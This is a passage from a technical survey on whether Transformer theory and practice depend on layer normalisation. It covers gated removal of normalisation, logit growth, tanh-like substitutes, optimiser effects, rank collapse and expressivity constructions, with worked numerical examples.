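Removing all of GPT-2's LayerNorms in one step ruins it, but the trouble is the suddenness rather than the number. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, faded out all the chosen normalisations together. Their layer, TaperNorm, mixes RMSNorm with a fixed scaling:

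$$\text{TaperNorm}(x;g)=g\,\frac{x}{\text{RMS}(x)}\odot\gamma+(1-g)\,c\,x\odot\tilde\gamma .$$

The gate $g$ starts at 1, where the layer is ordinary RMSNorm, and falls smoothly to 0, where it is a linear map that folds into the next weight matrix. The gains $\gamma$ and $\tilde\gamma$ go on learning. The constant $c$ is set once, just before the gate starts to close, so that the two branches agree as well as possible in the least-squares sense:

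$$c=\frac{\mathbb E\big[\lVert x\odot\gamma\rVert^2/\text{RMS}(x)\big]}{\mathbb E\big[\lVert x\odot\gamma\rVert^2\big]}.$$

For the worked example with unit gains, the squared lengths are 8, 2 and 50, so $c=(4+2+10)/60=0.27$. Long vectors dominate both sums, so the third token becomes $(0.27,1.87)$, fairly close to its normalised value of $(0.2,1.4)$, but the first becomes $(0.53,0.53)$, where RMSNorm gives $(1,1)$. At $g=0.5$ the third token is $(0.23,1.63)$, halfway between its normalised and scaled values, and the rest of the network can adapt to this change before the gate closes further.

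Kanavalau and colleagues trained eight-block models with 1 to 30 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. Fading out every normalisation except the final one raised the validation loss by 1.5% at 1 million parameters and 0.7% at 30 million (from 1.277 to 1.286). Fading out the final one as well raised it by 1.8% and 0.8%. Fading out all of them was less reliable, and the average at 9 million parameters excludes one bad run.

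On GPT-2 the gate did about as well as the staged procedure. For GPT-2 XL the loss on OpenWebText was 2.514 with the final LayerNorm kept and 2.531 without it, slightly worse than the 2.505 of Baroni and colleagues. For GPT-2 Small both versions were slightly better than theirs. The difference was larger on the unfiltered Pile, where the two XL models had losses of 2.53 and 2.65, compared with 130 for the XL model of Baroni and colleagues.

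### Why the final normalisation is different

The normalisation before the output controls something that the internal ones don't, namely how large the logits can become. Kanavalau and colleagues prove this in a few lines. Let $h$ be the last vector of the residual stream and $\ell$ the loss. With $\varepsilon=0$, normalisation ignores length, so $\text{Norm}(ah)=\text{Norm}(h)$ for every $a>0$. The loss at $ah$ is then the same for every $a$, and its derivative in $a$ is zero. At $a=1$ this derivative is the inner product of the gradient with $h$:

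$$\langle\nabla_h\ell,\,h\rangle=0 .$$

The gradient has no component along $h$, which means that lengthening $h$ cannot reduce the loss.

Without the final normalisation, the logits are $z=W_{\text{out}}h$, where $W_{\text{out}}$ is the output matrix, and they grow in proportion to $h$. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to $z$ is $p-e_y$, where $p$ holds the predicted probabilities and $e_y$ has a 1 at the correct token $y$ and zeros elsewhere. Therefore

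$$\langle\nabla_h\ell,\,h\rangle=\sum_i p_iz_i-z_y\;\le\;-(1-p_y)\,m ,$$

where $m$ is the margin by which the correct logit beats the next largest. The inequality holds because every other logit is at most $z_y-m$. Whenever the model already ranks the correct token first, the right-hand side is negative, and a small gradient step on $h$ makes it longer.

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, $h=(2,1,0)$, and $W_{\text{out}}$ is the identity. The probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first token is correct, the inner product is $1.58-2=-0.42$, which is below the upper bound of $-0.33$. The next table shows how the loss changes as $h$ gets longer without changing direction.

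| Vector before the output | Loss if token 1 is correct | Loss if token 2 is correct |
|---|---|---|
| $h$, no final normalisation | 0.41 | 1.41 |
| $2h$, no final normalisation | 0.14 | 2.14 |
| $10h$, no final normalisation | 0.00005 | 10.00 |
| $h$, $2h$ or $10h$, with RMSNorm | 0.51 | 1.29 |

Longer vectors reduce the loss on right answers and increase it on wrong ones. A model that is mostly right on its training data can therefore keep lowering its loss by lengthening its vectors. On unfamiliar data, the loss from each mistake then grows in proportion to the length. A loss of 5 million on one token, as in the converted GPT-2 XL, requires two logits that differ by about 5 million. With fixed weights, a final normalisation limits how far apart two logits can be.

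Kanavalau and colleagues call this growth "logit chasing", and they observed it in their TinyStories models when they removed the final normalisation without replacing it. The experiment is needed alongside their proof because the proof describes a step on $h$ itself, while training updates the weights that produce $h$. Some growth is still possible with a final normalisation, since its gain and $W_{\text{out}}$ can increase, but this scales the logits of every token at once.

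Their remedy is a penalty $\lambda(\text{RMS}(h)-s)^2$, with a target $s$ that they freeze when the gate starts to close. Its gradient points along $h$, and the inner product of the gradient with $h$ is $2\lambda\,\text{RMS}(h)\,(\text{RMS}(h)-s)$ when $\varepsilon=0$. In the example, with $\lambda=1$, this cancels the push of 0.42 once the root mean square exceeds the target by 0.16. The penalty of Baroni and colleagues compares each vector with the current batch average, which discourages differences in length but lets the average drift. That may be one reason only their XL model exploded on the Pile, though the two fine-tuning procedures also differ in other ways.

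A relaxed model trained with cross-entropy and no final normalisation inherently has this tendency. If its weights grow without limit, the missing normalisation may be the cause. Squared error, which most theory papers on in-context regression use, doesn't favour unlimited growth in this way because it penalises overshooting the label as much as undershooting it.

### What becomes provable

Removing normalisation from a trained network can make exact guarantees possible. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) built a GPT-2-sized model for use with automated theorem provers. The model uses sparsemax instead of softmax and LeakyReLU instead of GELU. Sparsemax is a piecewise-linear function that can set attention weights to exactly zero, and LeakyReLU is a version of ReLU with a small slope for negative inputs. Both suit a prover that works with linear pieces, but LayerNorm does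 not, because it contains a square root and a division.

Somani first trained a model from scratch with BandNorm, a piecewise-linear replacement for LayerNorm. This change alone raised the loss on OpenWebText from 3.134 to 3.318. Removing LayerNorm after training raised the loss much less. Over 5,000 further steps, Somani converted all 25 LayerNorms of the sparsemax model to fixed maps and folded them into the neighbouring weights. The loss rose from 3.1969 to 3.2056.

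This figure probably makes the method look better than it is. Somani compared the result with the model before the extra training, which used about 1.3 billion tokens, and not with a copy that had the same extra training but kept LayerNorm. Measured the same way, GPT-2 Small improved by 0.02 when Baroni and colleagues removed its LayerNorm.

With the final normalisation gone, each logit is a linear function of the last residual vector, $u_t^\top h+b_t$. If the correct token $y$ beats token $t$ by a margin $m_t$, and every coordinate of $h$ may move by up to $\epsilon$, the margin can shrink by at most $\epsilon\lVert u_y-u_t\rVert_1$. The prediction is therefore safe up to exactly

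$$\epsilon_{\max}=\min_{t\neq y}\frac{m_t}{\lVert u_y-u_t\rVert_1}.$$

For instance, a margin of 2 and a weight difference of 100 give a radius of 0.02. Somani computed this radius for a small part of the network that chooses between closing quotation marks, and it was at least 0.015 on all 1,280 listed prompts.

In a much smaller model with BandNorm, the prover could not resolve the same question for half of the inputs, because a perturbation might cross from one linear piece to another. Without normalisation, it resolved the question for all of them. Attention was still an obstacle at GPT-2 scale because the product of queries and keys is not linear. Somani had to replace the relevant attention head with a hand-checkable program, so the guarantee applies to the rebuilt circuit, not to the language model as trained.

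### Training without normalisation

All the successes so far began with a normalised network. Replacing normalisation by a linear map before training is much harder, as Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, found. They replaced every normalisation in ViT-Base, a Transformer that classifies images, with a function applied to each coordinate separately:

$$y=\gamma f(\alpha x)+\beta .$$

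Training diverged with $f(z)=z$, the linear map of the relaxed models. Clipping this function to the range from −1 to 1 made training work, with an accuracy of 82.2% compared with 82.3% for LayerNorm. Unbounded functions that grow slowly also worked. Training succeeded with $\ln(z^2+1)$, given the sign of $z$, but $z^{2/3}$ grew too fast. According to Chen and colleagues, fast-growing functions let the variance build up, which causes very large gradients at the start of training.

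Linear replacements may still train in some cases. Kanavalau and colleagues cite earlier methods, such as Fixup and ReZero, that train deep networks without normalisation by choosing initial weights carefully or starting every residual branch at zero. A small theoretical model may also be too shallow to diverge. But if a theorist drops normalisation from a large Transformer and keeps the rest standard, the network being analysed may not train.

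The practical substitutes for layer normalisation are bounded functions. Dynamic Tanh uses $f=\tanh$. Derf, which Chen and colleagues found by searching many candidates, uses the error function, a rescaled version of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, and adds a learned shift to its input. On GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, LayerNorm and Derf both reached a validation loss of 2.94, and Dynamic Tanh reached 2.97. Derf did better than LayerNorm in image classification and several other domains. But Chen and colleagues found that both substitutes fitted the training data less well than normalisation in all ten models they checked, and they suggest that the substitutes mildly restrain overfitting.

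Neither function is linear. *LENS* (2026) makes this explicit by writing each as a gain that depends on the input. For Dynamic Tanh near zero,

$$\tanh(\alpha x)\approx\alpha\Big(1-\frac{\alpha^2x^2}{3}\Big)x ,$$

so the gain falls as the coordinate grows. The formula holds only for small $\alpha x$, but the trend continues. With $\alpha=0.5$, the ratio of output to input is 0.49 at $x=0.5$, 0.24 at $x=4$ and 0.05 at $x=20$.

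Dynamic Tanh also behaves differently from normalisation. RMSNorm discards a vector's length and preserves its direction. With $\alpha=0.5$, Dynamic Tanh sends the third token $(1,7)$ of the worked example to $(0.46,1.00)$ and its double $(2,14)$ to $(0.76,1.00)$. The second coordinate is already close to tanh's maximum of 1, so doubling the vector changes the output's direction but hardly changes its largest entry. Good results with Dynamic Tanh are evidence that a Transformer can work without a shared divisor, but they do not support a relaxed model in which normalisation is linear or absent.

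A model described as "normalisation-free" may still use normalisation. *Demystifying Manifold Constraints in LLM Pre-training* (2026) applies the term to a 330-million-parameter model after removing all its learnable RMSNorm layers. The model still normalises the output of attention, the queries and keys, and part of the feed-forward layer, but without learned gains. The difficulty for a proof comes from the normalisation itself, not the gains, so it remains in this model.

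### The amount of training data

Whether Dynamic Tanh helps or hurts depends on how much data the network sees. In *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?*, Verma (2026) trained GPT-2-style models on subsets of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, for 5,000 steps each. The table shows how much Dynamic Tanh changed the validation loss relative to LayerNorm, so negative numbers are improvements.

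| Parameters | 1M tokens | 10M tokens | 118M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64M | −27.3% | +5.9% | +18.8% |
| 124M | −9.6% | −12.3% | +12.8% |
| 354M | +4.3% | −24.1% | +13.4% |
| 1.3B | +2.1% | −1.8% | +10.4% |
| 3.78B | +1.7% | not run | +27.9% |

At 64 million parameters, Dynamic Tanh's validation loss is 27% lower than LayerNorm's, but both models predict new text poorly. The training run passes over the 1 million tokens about 160 times, and the LayerNorm model memorises them, with a training loss of 0.12 and a validation loss of 9.38. Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give a loss of 10.82. Dynamic Tanh memorises less, with a training loss of 2.47 and a validation loss of 6.82.

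Verma's explanation is that tanh limits what the network can represent. About half the inputs to tanh lie in its flat part at 1 million tokens, compared with 23% at 118 million. Two controls fit this explanation. Replacing tanh with a hard clip gives the same pattern, with −33% at 1 million tokens and +26% at 118 million. At 118 million tokens, a LayerNorm model with heavy dropout (randomly switching off half the units in training) has a loss of 4.30, close to Dynamic Tanh's 4.31.

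A third piece of evidence, the effect of the starting value of $\alpha$, is harder to interpret. Raising it from the usual default of 0.5 to 3 reduced the penalty at 118 million tokens from 42% to 15.5%. Verma takes this to mean that a larger $\alpha$ loosens the bound, but for a fixed input, a larger $\alpha$ moves tanh closer to its flat part. Slow learning may explain some of the penalty more simply, because doubling the number of steps cut it from 18.8% to about 10.6%.

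The 118-million-token runs also used little data by current standards. They had at most 1.84 tokens per parameter, while a common rule of thumb for efficient training is 20. *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (Byun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-style models at about 20 tokens per parameter. With 374 million parameters, Dynamic Tanh reached a loss of 3.299 and RMSNorm 3.216. With 1 billion parameters, the losses were 2.894 and 2.877, a difference of 0.6%. These are single training runs, but they suggest that the double-digit penalties result from short training and don't carry over to language models trained on the usual amount of data.

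Byun and colleagues point out that a bounded function limits each sublayer's input, but the residual stream can still grow with depth as the sublayers' outputs add up. Their layer rescales the input of tanh by a measured or estimated standard deviation. At 1 billion parameters it reached 2.802, better than RMSNorm, by restoring the dependence on the whole vector that Dynamic Tanh had removed.

Whether Dynamic Tanh trains reliably also depends on the architecture. In a Llama-style version of Verma's experiment, two of six Dynamic Tanh runs got stuck near their starting loss. In follow-up runs, the failures disappeared when Verma replaced SwiGLU with a feed-forward layer gated by GELU. Verma suspects that SwiGLU's multiplication produces large values that push tanh into its flat part.

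### The choice of optimiser

*Does Your Optimizer Care How You Normalize?* (Abouzeid, 2026) compared the substitutes under two optimisers. AdamW, the usual choice, scales each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients. Muon instead turns the gradient of each weight matrix into a nearly orthogonal matrix, so every update has about the same overall strength. The experiments trained Llama-style models with 1 billion parameters for 1,000 steps on about 1 billion tokens.

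| Layer | Loss with AdamW | Loss with Muon |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | 3.883 | 3.322 |
| Dynamic Tanh | 4.201 | 3.541 |
| Derf | 4.192 | 4.289 |

Under AdamW, the two substitutes trail RMSNorm by almost the same amount, 0.32 and 0.31. Under Muon, Dynamic Tanh's gap narrows to 0.22, while Derf's triples to 0.97. Derf is the only one of the three that does worse with Muon than with AdamW. Its training never crashes, and its gap after 100 steps is only 0.13, so a short trial run would not reveal the problem.

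The cause seems to be weight growth. By step 950, the feed-forward weights in the last layer were 2.2 times as large under Muon as under AdamW. Larger weights give larger inputs, and 83% of Derf's outputs in that layer were at the ceiling or floor, against 10% under AdamW. The error function flattens out sooner than tanh, reaching 99% of its maximum at 1.82 rather than 2.65. Lowering Derf's initial $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.3 recovered about 80% of the lost performance, and dividing most of the input by a running estimate of its standard deviation recovered 84%. In a single run, halving Muon's learning rate also reduced the gap to 0.28, so the result depends on these settings at least as much as on the optimiser.

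RMSNorm avoids the problem because its divisor grows with the activations. If the weights that produce a vector double, the next sublayer still receives a vector of the usual size. Neither a fixed function nor a linear map makes this correction. Normalisation is useful in training partly because it makes the choice of learning rate, optimiser and initial weights less critical. An analysis of a single run in a relaxed model cannot show this benefit, because it fixes all three.

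### Consequences for a relaxed model

A claim about what a transformer can represent can safely leave out normalisation if it concerns average performance on ordinary text. GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm has a loss within 0.025 of the control's, so weights that perform almost as well without normalisation exist. A worst-case claim is riskier, because the same model has losses in the millions on a few strange inputs. Constructions that use normalisation as a computing step, and theorems about very deep networks, raise separate issues.

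The evidence is against leaving out normalisation when the claim is about training. The fixed linear map that works in the finished GPT-2 made ViT-Base diverge when Chen and colleagues used it from the start of training, and TaperNorm succeeds by keeping normalisation through the early steps. A theorem on gradient descent without normalisation therefore needs its own argument that it transfers to real networks, which Baroni and colleagues do not supply. It would be more defensible to apply their result to the end of training, by starting the relaxed model from weights that a normalised network has already reached and analysing the fine-tuning from there.

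The evidence is also limited in model size and architecture. GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion parameters and uses LayerNorm once before each sublayer. Baroni and colleagues left newer designs, some of which also normalise queries and keys, to future work. The language models above kept a nonlinear feed-forward layer throughout, so their small losses don't show what would happen if GELU were removed at the same time.

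## Where proofs depend on layer normalisation

GPT-2 can perform almost as well on ordinary text without its LayerNorms, but theorems about very deep networks, or about what a Transformer can compute, may still depend on them.

### Collapse in networks made only of attention

The tokens form the rows of a matrix $X$, whose rank is the number of linearly independent rows. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas proved in 2021 that softmax attention without residual connections or feed-forward layers loses rank doubly exponentially with depth. All tokens converge to one vector, and the number of decimal places on which they agree grows exponentially with depth.

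A short calculation shows where this speed comes from. Suppose the tokens are already close together, so that $x_j=x+\delta_j$ with every $\delta_j$ of size about $\delta$. With $M=W_Q^\top W_K/\sqrt{d_k}$, the scores are

$$s_{ij}=x^\top Mx+\delta_i^\top Mx+x^\top M\delta_j+\delta_i^\top M\delta_j .$$

Softmax cancels the terms $x^\top Mx$ and $\delta_i^\top Mx$ because they do not depend on $j$. The term $x^\top M\delta_j$ is the same for every query, so only $\delta_i^\top M\delta_j$, which is of order $\delta^2$, makes two queries attend differently. Each query's attention weights sum to 1, so $x$ drops out of the difference between the two outputs. What remains is a sum of $\delta_j$ terms with coefficients of order $\delta^2$, so the difference is of order $\delta^3$. Ignoring constants, a spread of 0.1 becomes 0.001 after one layer and $10^{-9}$ after two.

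This argument requires every token to attend to every other. Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* that collapse also happens with causal masks and many sparse ones, though their bound is only exponential. Each layer multiplies the bound by $(1-\epsilon^r)^{1/r}$, where $\epsilon$ is the smallest weight on any permitted connection and $r$ is the number of layers that the best-placed token needs to influence all the others. For $\epsilon=0.1$, the factor is 0.9 at $r=1$ and 0.9997 at $r=3$. Since this is an upper bound on the spread, it suggests, but doesn't prove, that tokens collapse more slowly under local attention.

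The bound concerns a distance, not the rank itself. As Arangath Joseph, Zeilinger and colleagues (2024) explain in *Lambda-Skip Connections*, the output of a network with finitely many layers has full rank with probability 1, so the exact rank says little. Papers on collapse instead measure how far the tokens are from their mean $\bar x$:

$$\mu(X)=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\lVert x_i-\bar x\rVert^2}.$$

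The tokens $(1,0)$ and $(1,0.01)$ have rank 2 but a distance of only 0.007.

### How normalisation can prevent collapse

Normalisation divides each row of $X$ by a positive number. In matrix form it replaces $X$ by $DX$, where $D$ is diagonal and invertible, so the rank stays the same. The mean subtraction and bias of LayerNorm can each change the rank by at most one. Dong and colleagues suggested that normalisation therefore plays no role in collapse, but Wu and colleagues found an error in their argument. The original argument multiplies $X$ by $D$ on the right, where $D$ would merge with the value matrix and leave an ordinary attention network, but $D$ belongs on the left because each token has its own divisor.

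Layer normalisation changes the vectors that the next layer averages. With equal attention weights, the tokens $(1,0)$ and $(0,9)$ average to $(0.5,4.5)$, which points 84° away from the first token. If normalisation first scales both tokens to length 1, the average is $(0.5,0.5)$, which points 45° away. The next layer's attention scores also change, because they are inner products of the rescaled vectors.

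Wu and colleagues used this effect to construct a network that does not collapse. It has two tokens, a causal mask and zero query and key matrices, so the second token always gives equal weight to itself and the first. The value matrix sends $(a,b)$ to $(a,\,b+wa)$ for some $w>1$, and normalisation scales each result to length 1. If $w=1.25$ and the tokens are $(0,1)$ and $(-0.8,-0.6)$, the first token does not change. The second is averaged with the first to give $(-0.4,0.2)$, which the value matrix sends to $(-0.4,-0.3)$. Normalisation then returns it to $(-0.8,-0.6)$, so the tokens stay 127° apart at any depth.

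Without normalisation, the second token goes from $(-0.8,-0.6)$ to $(-0.4,-0.3)$, then $(-0.2,0.1)$, then $(-0.1,0.425)$, and converges to $(0,1)$, as does the first token. The value matrix pushes the second token away from the first, but the push is proportional to the second token's first coordinate, which halves at every layer. Normalisation restores that coordinate after each layer.

With layer normalisation, whether tokens collapse depends on the value matrices. Wu and colleagues proved that collapse is still exponential if the initial tokens are linearly independent and every value matrix is orthogonal, meaning that it preserves lengths and angles. For a causal mask, they instead require that no two initial tokens point more than 90° apart. They also proved that, with a causal mask, other value matrices keep a set of inputs of positive measure from collapsing. The same weights have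 at least $2^k$ fixed configurations of every rank $k$ up to the maximum. But in their simulations few starting points led to any particular configuration, so the theorem doesn't show that a typical input keeps a high rank.

The experiments used BERT, a Transformer with full attention, on 3,000 excerpts from Wikipedia. In randomly initialised networks of attention layers, adding LayerNorm alone kept the distance well above zero. In pretrained networks, LayerNorm helped only when combined with other components, such as residual connections.

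A proof that attention collapses in a network without normalisation therefore does not carry over to one with normalisation, even if both networks lack residual connections and feed-forward layers. To carry over, the proof would have to restrict the value matrices, and nothing forces trained value matrices to be orthogonal.

### Rank neutrality

*Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (Cirrincione, 2026) seems to contradict this. Cirrincione proves that, under mild conditions, LayerNorm without a bias preserves the rank of $X$ exactly, and concludes that it "neither contributes to nor mitigates rank collapse".

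The theorem is compatible with the results of Wu and colleagues, but the conclusion is not. In the two-token example, the rank is exactly 2 at every layer with or without normalisation, yet only the unnormalised tokens converge. More generally, the attention matrix of a causal softmax layer is triangular with positive numbers on its diagonal, so it is invertible, and only the value matrix can lower the exact rank. Preserving the rank at each layer does not determine whether the tokens converge over many layers. Cirrincione describes Wu and colleagues' work as being about the speed of collapse, but their example shows that normalisation can also determine whether collapse happens.

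Cirrincione further claims that LayerNorm preserves the affine rank, which is the dimension of the smallest point, line, plane or higher-dimensional flat containing all the tokens. This is false because the affine rank can rise, and the proof only rules out a fall. For example, the tokens $(1,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ lie on a line, but dividing each by its root mean square gives $(1.41,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, which form a triangle. LayerNorm likewise raises the affine rank of the four-dimensional tokens made by appending each vector's negative to it.

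### Residual connections

Residual connections are the usual remedy for collapse, but whether they work can depend on normalisation. For example, with tokens $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, uniform attention and an identity value matrix, each layer adds the mean of the tokens to both, giving $(1.5,0.5)$ and $(0.5,1.5)$, then $(2.5,1.5)$ and $(1.5,2.5)$. Their difference never changes, so $\mu$ stays at 1 and by this measure there is no collapse. But the cosine of the angle between them rises from 0 to 0.6 to 0.88 and tends to 1. A final normalisation discards their lengths, so the distance between the normalised tokens tends to zero as layers are added.

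Arangath Joseph and colleagues studied a stronger residual connection, which multiplies the input by a number $\lambda$ before adding the attention output and normalising. They proved a lower bound on $\mu$ when $\lambda$ is large enough relative to the attention output and the input is far enough from collapse. The bound shrinks by a constant factor per layer, so it limits how fast a network of fixed depth can collapse but does not rule out collapse as depth goes to infinity.

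### Tokens moving on a sphere

Another line of theory builds normalisation into the model. It treats depth as continuous time and each token as a particle on the unit sphere. Rigollet (2026), in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, writes the motion of token $i$ as

$$\dot x_i=P_{x_i}\Big(\sum_j\alpha_{ij}x_j\Big),\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{\beta x_i^\top x_j}}{\sum_\ell e^{\beta x_i^\top x_\ell}} .$$

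The query, key and value matrices are the identity, $\beta$ controls how sharply attention focuses, and $P_{x_i}$ removes the component along $x_i$ so that the token stays on the sphere. In three or more dimensions, almost every starting arrangement ends with all tokens at one point. The tokens converge exponentially fast if they start within one hemisphere. Before they merge, they can spend a long time in several separate clusters.

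Without layer normalisation, tokens in this model that have already aligned would obey $\dot x=x$, so their lengths would grow as $e^t$ instead of staying fixed, and their scores would grow as $e^{2t}$. Rigollet also studies an "unnormalised" version, but it leaves out softmax normalisation and keeps the tokens on the sphere, so its clustering is not evidence that layer normalisation is unnecessary.

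The placement of normalisation determines how fast the clusters form. Karagodin, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Normalization in Attention Dynamics*, followed only the direction $\theta_j=x_j/r_j$ of each token, where $r_j$ is its length, because the final normalisation discards length anyway. For every placement they obtained

$$\dot\theta_j=\frac{1}{s_j}\,P_{\theta_j}\big(A_j(\theta)\big),$$

where $A_j$ is the attention output and $s_j$ slows the motion down. In post-norm networks $s_j=1$. In pre-norm networks $s_j=r_j$, because an update of a given size turns a long vector less than a short one. Once pre-norm tokens align, each layer lengthens them by about the same amount, so $r_j$ grows in proportion to $t$.

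Karagodin and colleagues started from tokens at right angles to one another, so at any given time every pair has the same cosine similarity $\gamma$. Once the tokens have nearly clustered, the gap $1-\gamma$ shrinks at the rate $2(1-\gamma)/s$, so it falls as $e^{-2t}$ in post-norm and as $1/t^2$ in pre-norm. A result on how quickly tokens cluster in post-norm networks is therefore a poor guide to pre-norm language models, even though both normalise every token.

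In peri-norm networks, which also normalise the sublayer's output, $s_j=r_j\lVert A_j\rVert$. Random tokens nearly cancel when averaged, so $\lVert A_j\rVert$ is small and the first layers move the tokens much further than they do in the other two designs. In later layers, the tokens slow down, just as they do in pre-norm networks.

These rates depend on how token lengths grow, which depends on the weights. Karagodin and colleagues acknowledge that token lengths in pre-norm networks with random weights grow as $\sqrt t$ rather than $t$. For pre-norm networks trained with weight decay, *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* gives an upper bound on token length that is exponential in depth. The table shows how each kind of growth would affect the gap if nothing else in the equation changed.

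| Growth of token length | Gap at large $t$ | Factor by which the gap shrinks from $t=10$ to $t=20$ |
|---|---|---|
| None (post-norm) | $e^{-2t}$ | 490 million |
| $\sqrt t$ (pre-norm, random weights) | $e^{-4\sqrt t}$ | 190 |
| $t$ (pre-norm, identity weights) | $1/t^2$ | 4 |
| $e^t$ (exponential growth) | a positive constant | 1.0001 |

Only the rows for post-norm and for pre-norm with identity weights describe cases that Karagodin and colleagues proved. With exponential growth, the tokens would stop turning before they met.

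Karagodin and colleagues relax the restriction to identity matrices for queries and keys once the tokens lie in a narrow cone, but they keep the identity value matrix. That matrix is orthogonal, so it belongs to the class for which Wu and colleagues proved collapse even with normalisation. The models on the sphere also have no feed-forward layers. They explain how attention can pull tokens together and how normalisation changes how fast this happens, but they do not show that trained networks end in a single cluster.

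### Making normalisation harmless

Constructions commonly store every vector together with its negative so that they still work once normalisation is restored, as Yang and colleagues describe.

LayerNorm with unit gain maps $(3,1)$ to $(1,-1)$. The mirrored vector $(3,1,-3,-1)$ has mean 0 and standard deviation 2.24, so LayerNorm maps it to $(1.34,0.45,-1.34,-0.45)$. This preserves the signs and the ratio of 3 to 1, but not the magnitude. Mirroring is therefore enough for a construction that stores true and false as signs, but not for one that compares magnitudes across tokens.

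*Encoder–Decoder Transformers* (Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, 2026) removes this limitation by adding padding coordinates that give every token the same length. For the tokens $(3,1)$ and $(1,1)$, paddings of 0 and 2.83 bring both squared lengths to 10. After mirroring, both tokens have a standard deviation of 1.83, so a gain of 1.83 makes LayerNorm return its input unchanged. A network with normalisation can then simulate one without it.

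When numbers have fixed precision, a Transformer without normalisation can also simulate one with it. A token of fixed width can then take only finitely many values, so normalisation is a finite table of inputs and outputs, which a wide enough ReLU layer can store. Ahvonen and colleagues conclude that normalisation does not affect expressive power in this setting. But the table can be extremely large. A token with 512 coordinates of 16 bits each has $2^{8192}$ possible bit patterns, so the result doesn't show that networks of similar size have the same power with and without normalisation. The result also requires nonlinear feed-forward layers, so it doesn't support a simplified model that removes both normalisation and the nonlinearity.

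### Constructions that use normalisation

Some constructions use normalisation as a step in the computation. A network often needs to look up the token at position $q$. When it counts by averaging over the first $i$ tokens, however, it obtains $q/i$ and $1/i$ instead of $q$, and the divisor differs from token to token. The layer-norm hash, which Yang and colleagues set out, removes the divisor:

$$\text{lh}(q)=\text{LayerNorm}(q,1,-q,-1)=\sqrt{\frac{2}{q^2+1}}\,(q,1,-q,-1).$$

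Dividing all four inputs by $i$ leaves the output unchanged. The inner product of $\text{lh}(q)$ and $\text{lh}(j)$ is four times the cosine of the angle between them, so it is largest when $j=q$. A head that attends only to the highest score therefore selects the right token.

With softmax, the margin becomes a problem because the score of the right position exceeds that of the next one by only about $2/(q^2+q+1)^2$ for position $q$. The margin is 0.0002 for position 10 and $2\times10^{-8}$ for position 100. Near these scores, just below 4, 32-bit floating-point numbers are $2.4\times10^{-7}$ apart, so the scores of positions 100 and 101 round to the same number. The construction also needs to normalise four chosen coordinates, whereas a real layer normalises the whole vector. Yang and colleagues select the four coordinates by adding a linear map before the normalisation.

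Lookup doesn't require normalisation. If the position embedding contains both $j$ and $j^2$, the query $(q,1)$ and the key $(2j,-j^2)$ have the inner product $2qj-j^2$, which is largest at $j=q$ by a margin of 1 for every $q$. But restoring normalisation can break this version. For $q=3$, the products at positions 1, 2 and 3 are 5, 8 and 9. Dividing each key by the length of $(1,j,j^2)$ changes them to 2.9, 1.7 and 0.9, so the head picks position 1. A proof that uses this lookup without normalisation therefore needs padding, or some other repair, before it applies to the full architecture.

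Parity, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones has an odd number of ones, depends on layer normalisation in a different way. Changing any one symbol changes the answer. Yang and colleagues cite a theorem of Hahn (2020) that changing one of $n$ symbols moves every output by only order $1/n$ if the position embeddings are bounded and every operation on single tokens is Lipschitz. Such a network therefore can't recognise parity with high confidence on long strings. LayerNorm with $\varepsilon=0$ is not Lipschitz, because it turns $(\delta,-\delta)$ into $(1,-1)$ for every $\delta>0$, however small, so the theorem doesn't apply to networks that use it. Chiang and Cholak (2022) used it to recognise parity with arbitrarily high confidence.

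In real networks $\varepsilon$ is positive, so Hahn's limit still applies to long strings, though with a larger constant. With $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$, LayerNorm turns a difference of $\delta=1/n$ into 0.95 for $n=100$, 0.30 for $n=1{,}000$ and 0.03 for $n=10{,}000$. A relaxed model without normalisation therefore gives the right answer about parity as string length goes to infinity, but it may underestimate what real networks can do on strings of ordinary length.

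Normalisation also affects which tokens attention can pick out. Wu and colleagues report that Brody, Alon and Yahav found in 2023 that LayerNorm avoids "unselectable" keys, which can never get the highest attention score, and makes it easier to find the most frequent token. For example, among the keys $(2,0)$, $(0,2)$ and $(1,1)$, the third is unselectable because it is the midpoint of the other two, so its score is always the average of theirs. RMSNorm changes the keys to $(1.41,0)$, $(0,1.41)$ and $(1,1)$, and the query $(1,1)$ then gives scores of 1.41, 1.41 and 2. This works because RMSNorm puts the keys on a sphere, and no point on a sphere is an average of other points on it. Keys can become unselectable again if the key matrix reduces the number of coordinates, as it does in ordinary multi-head attention.

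Many of these proofs also assume hard attention, and their results depend on numerical precision. With constant precision, $1/n$ eventually rounds to zero, so normalisation has nothing to amplify. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, studied fixed-depth Transformers with many blank tokens added to the input. With constant precision, these compute exactly what constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can, which excludes parity. If precision grows with the logarithm of the input length, they match circuits that also have counting gates, which can compute parity. An expressivity theorem that leaves out normalisation should state its precision, because the effect of normalisation depends on it.

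### Which results survive without normalisation

| Result | Without normalisation |
|---|---|
| Attention alone collapses to one vector | Holds; restoring normalisation can prevent it for some value matrices |
| Suitable value matrices prevent collapse in attention-only networks (Wu and colleagues) | Fails if products of value matrices stay bounded |
| Tokens cluster on a sphere (Rigollet; Karagodin and colleagues) | Does not apply, since lengths are no longer fixed |
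| Fixed-precision expressive power (Ahvonen and colleagues) | Unchanged, given wide nonlinear feed-forward layers |
| Lookup by position | The layer-norm hash fails; embeddings that contain $j$ and $j^2$ work |
| Confident parity at every length, with bounded embeddings and Lipschitz feed-forward layers | Fails; it also fails with normalisation if $\varepsilon$ is fixed and positive |
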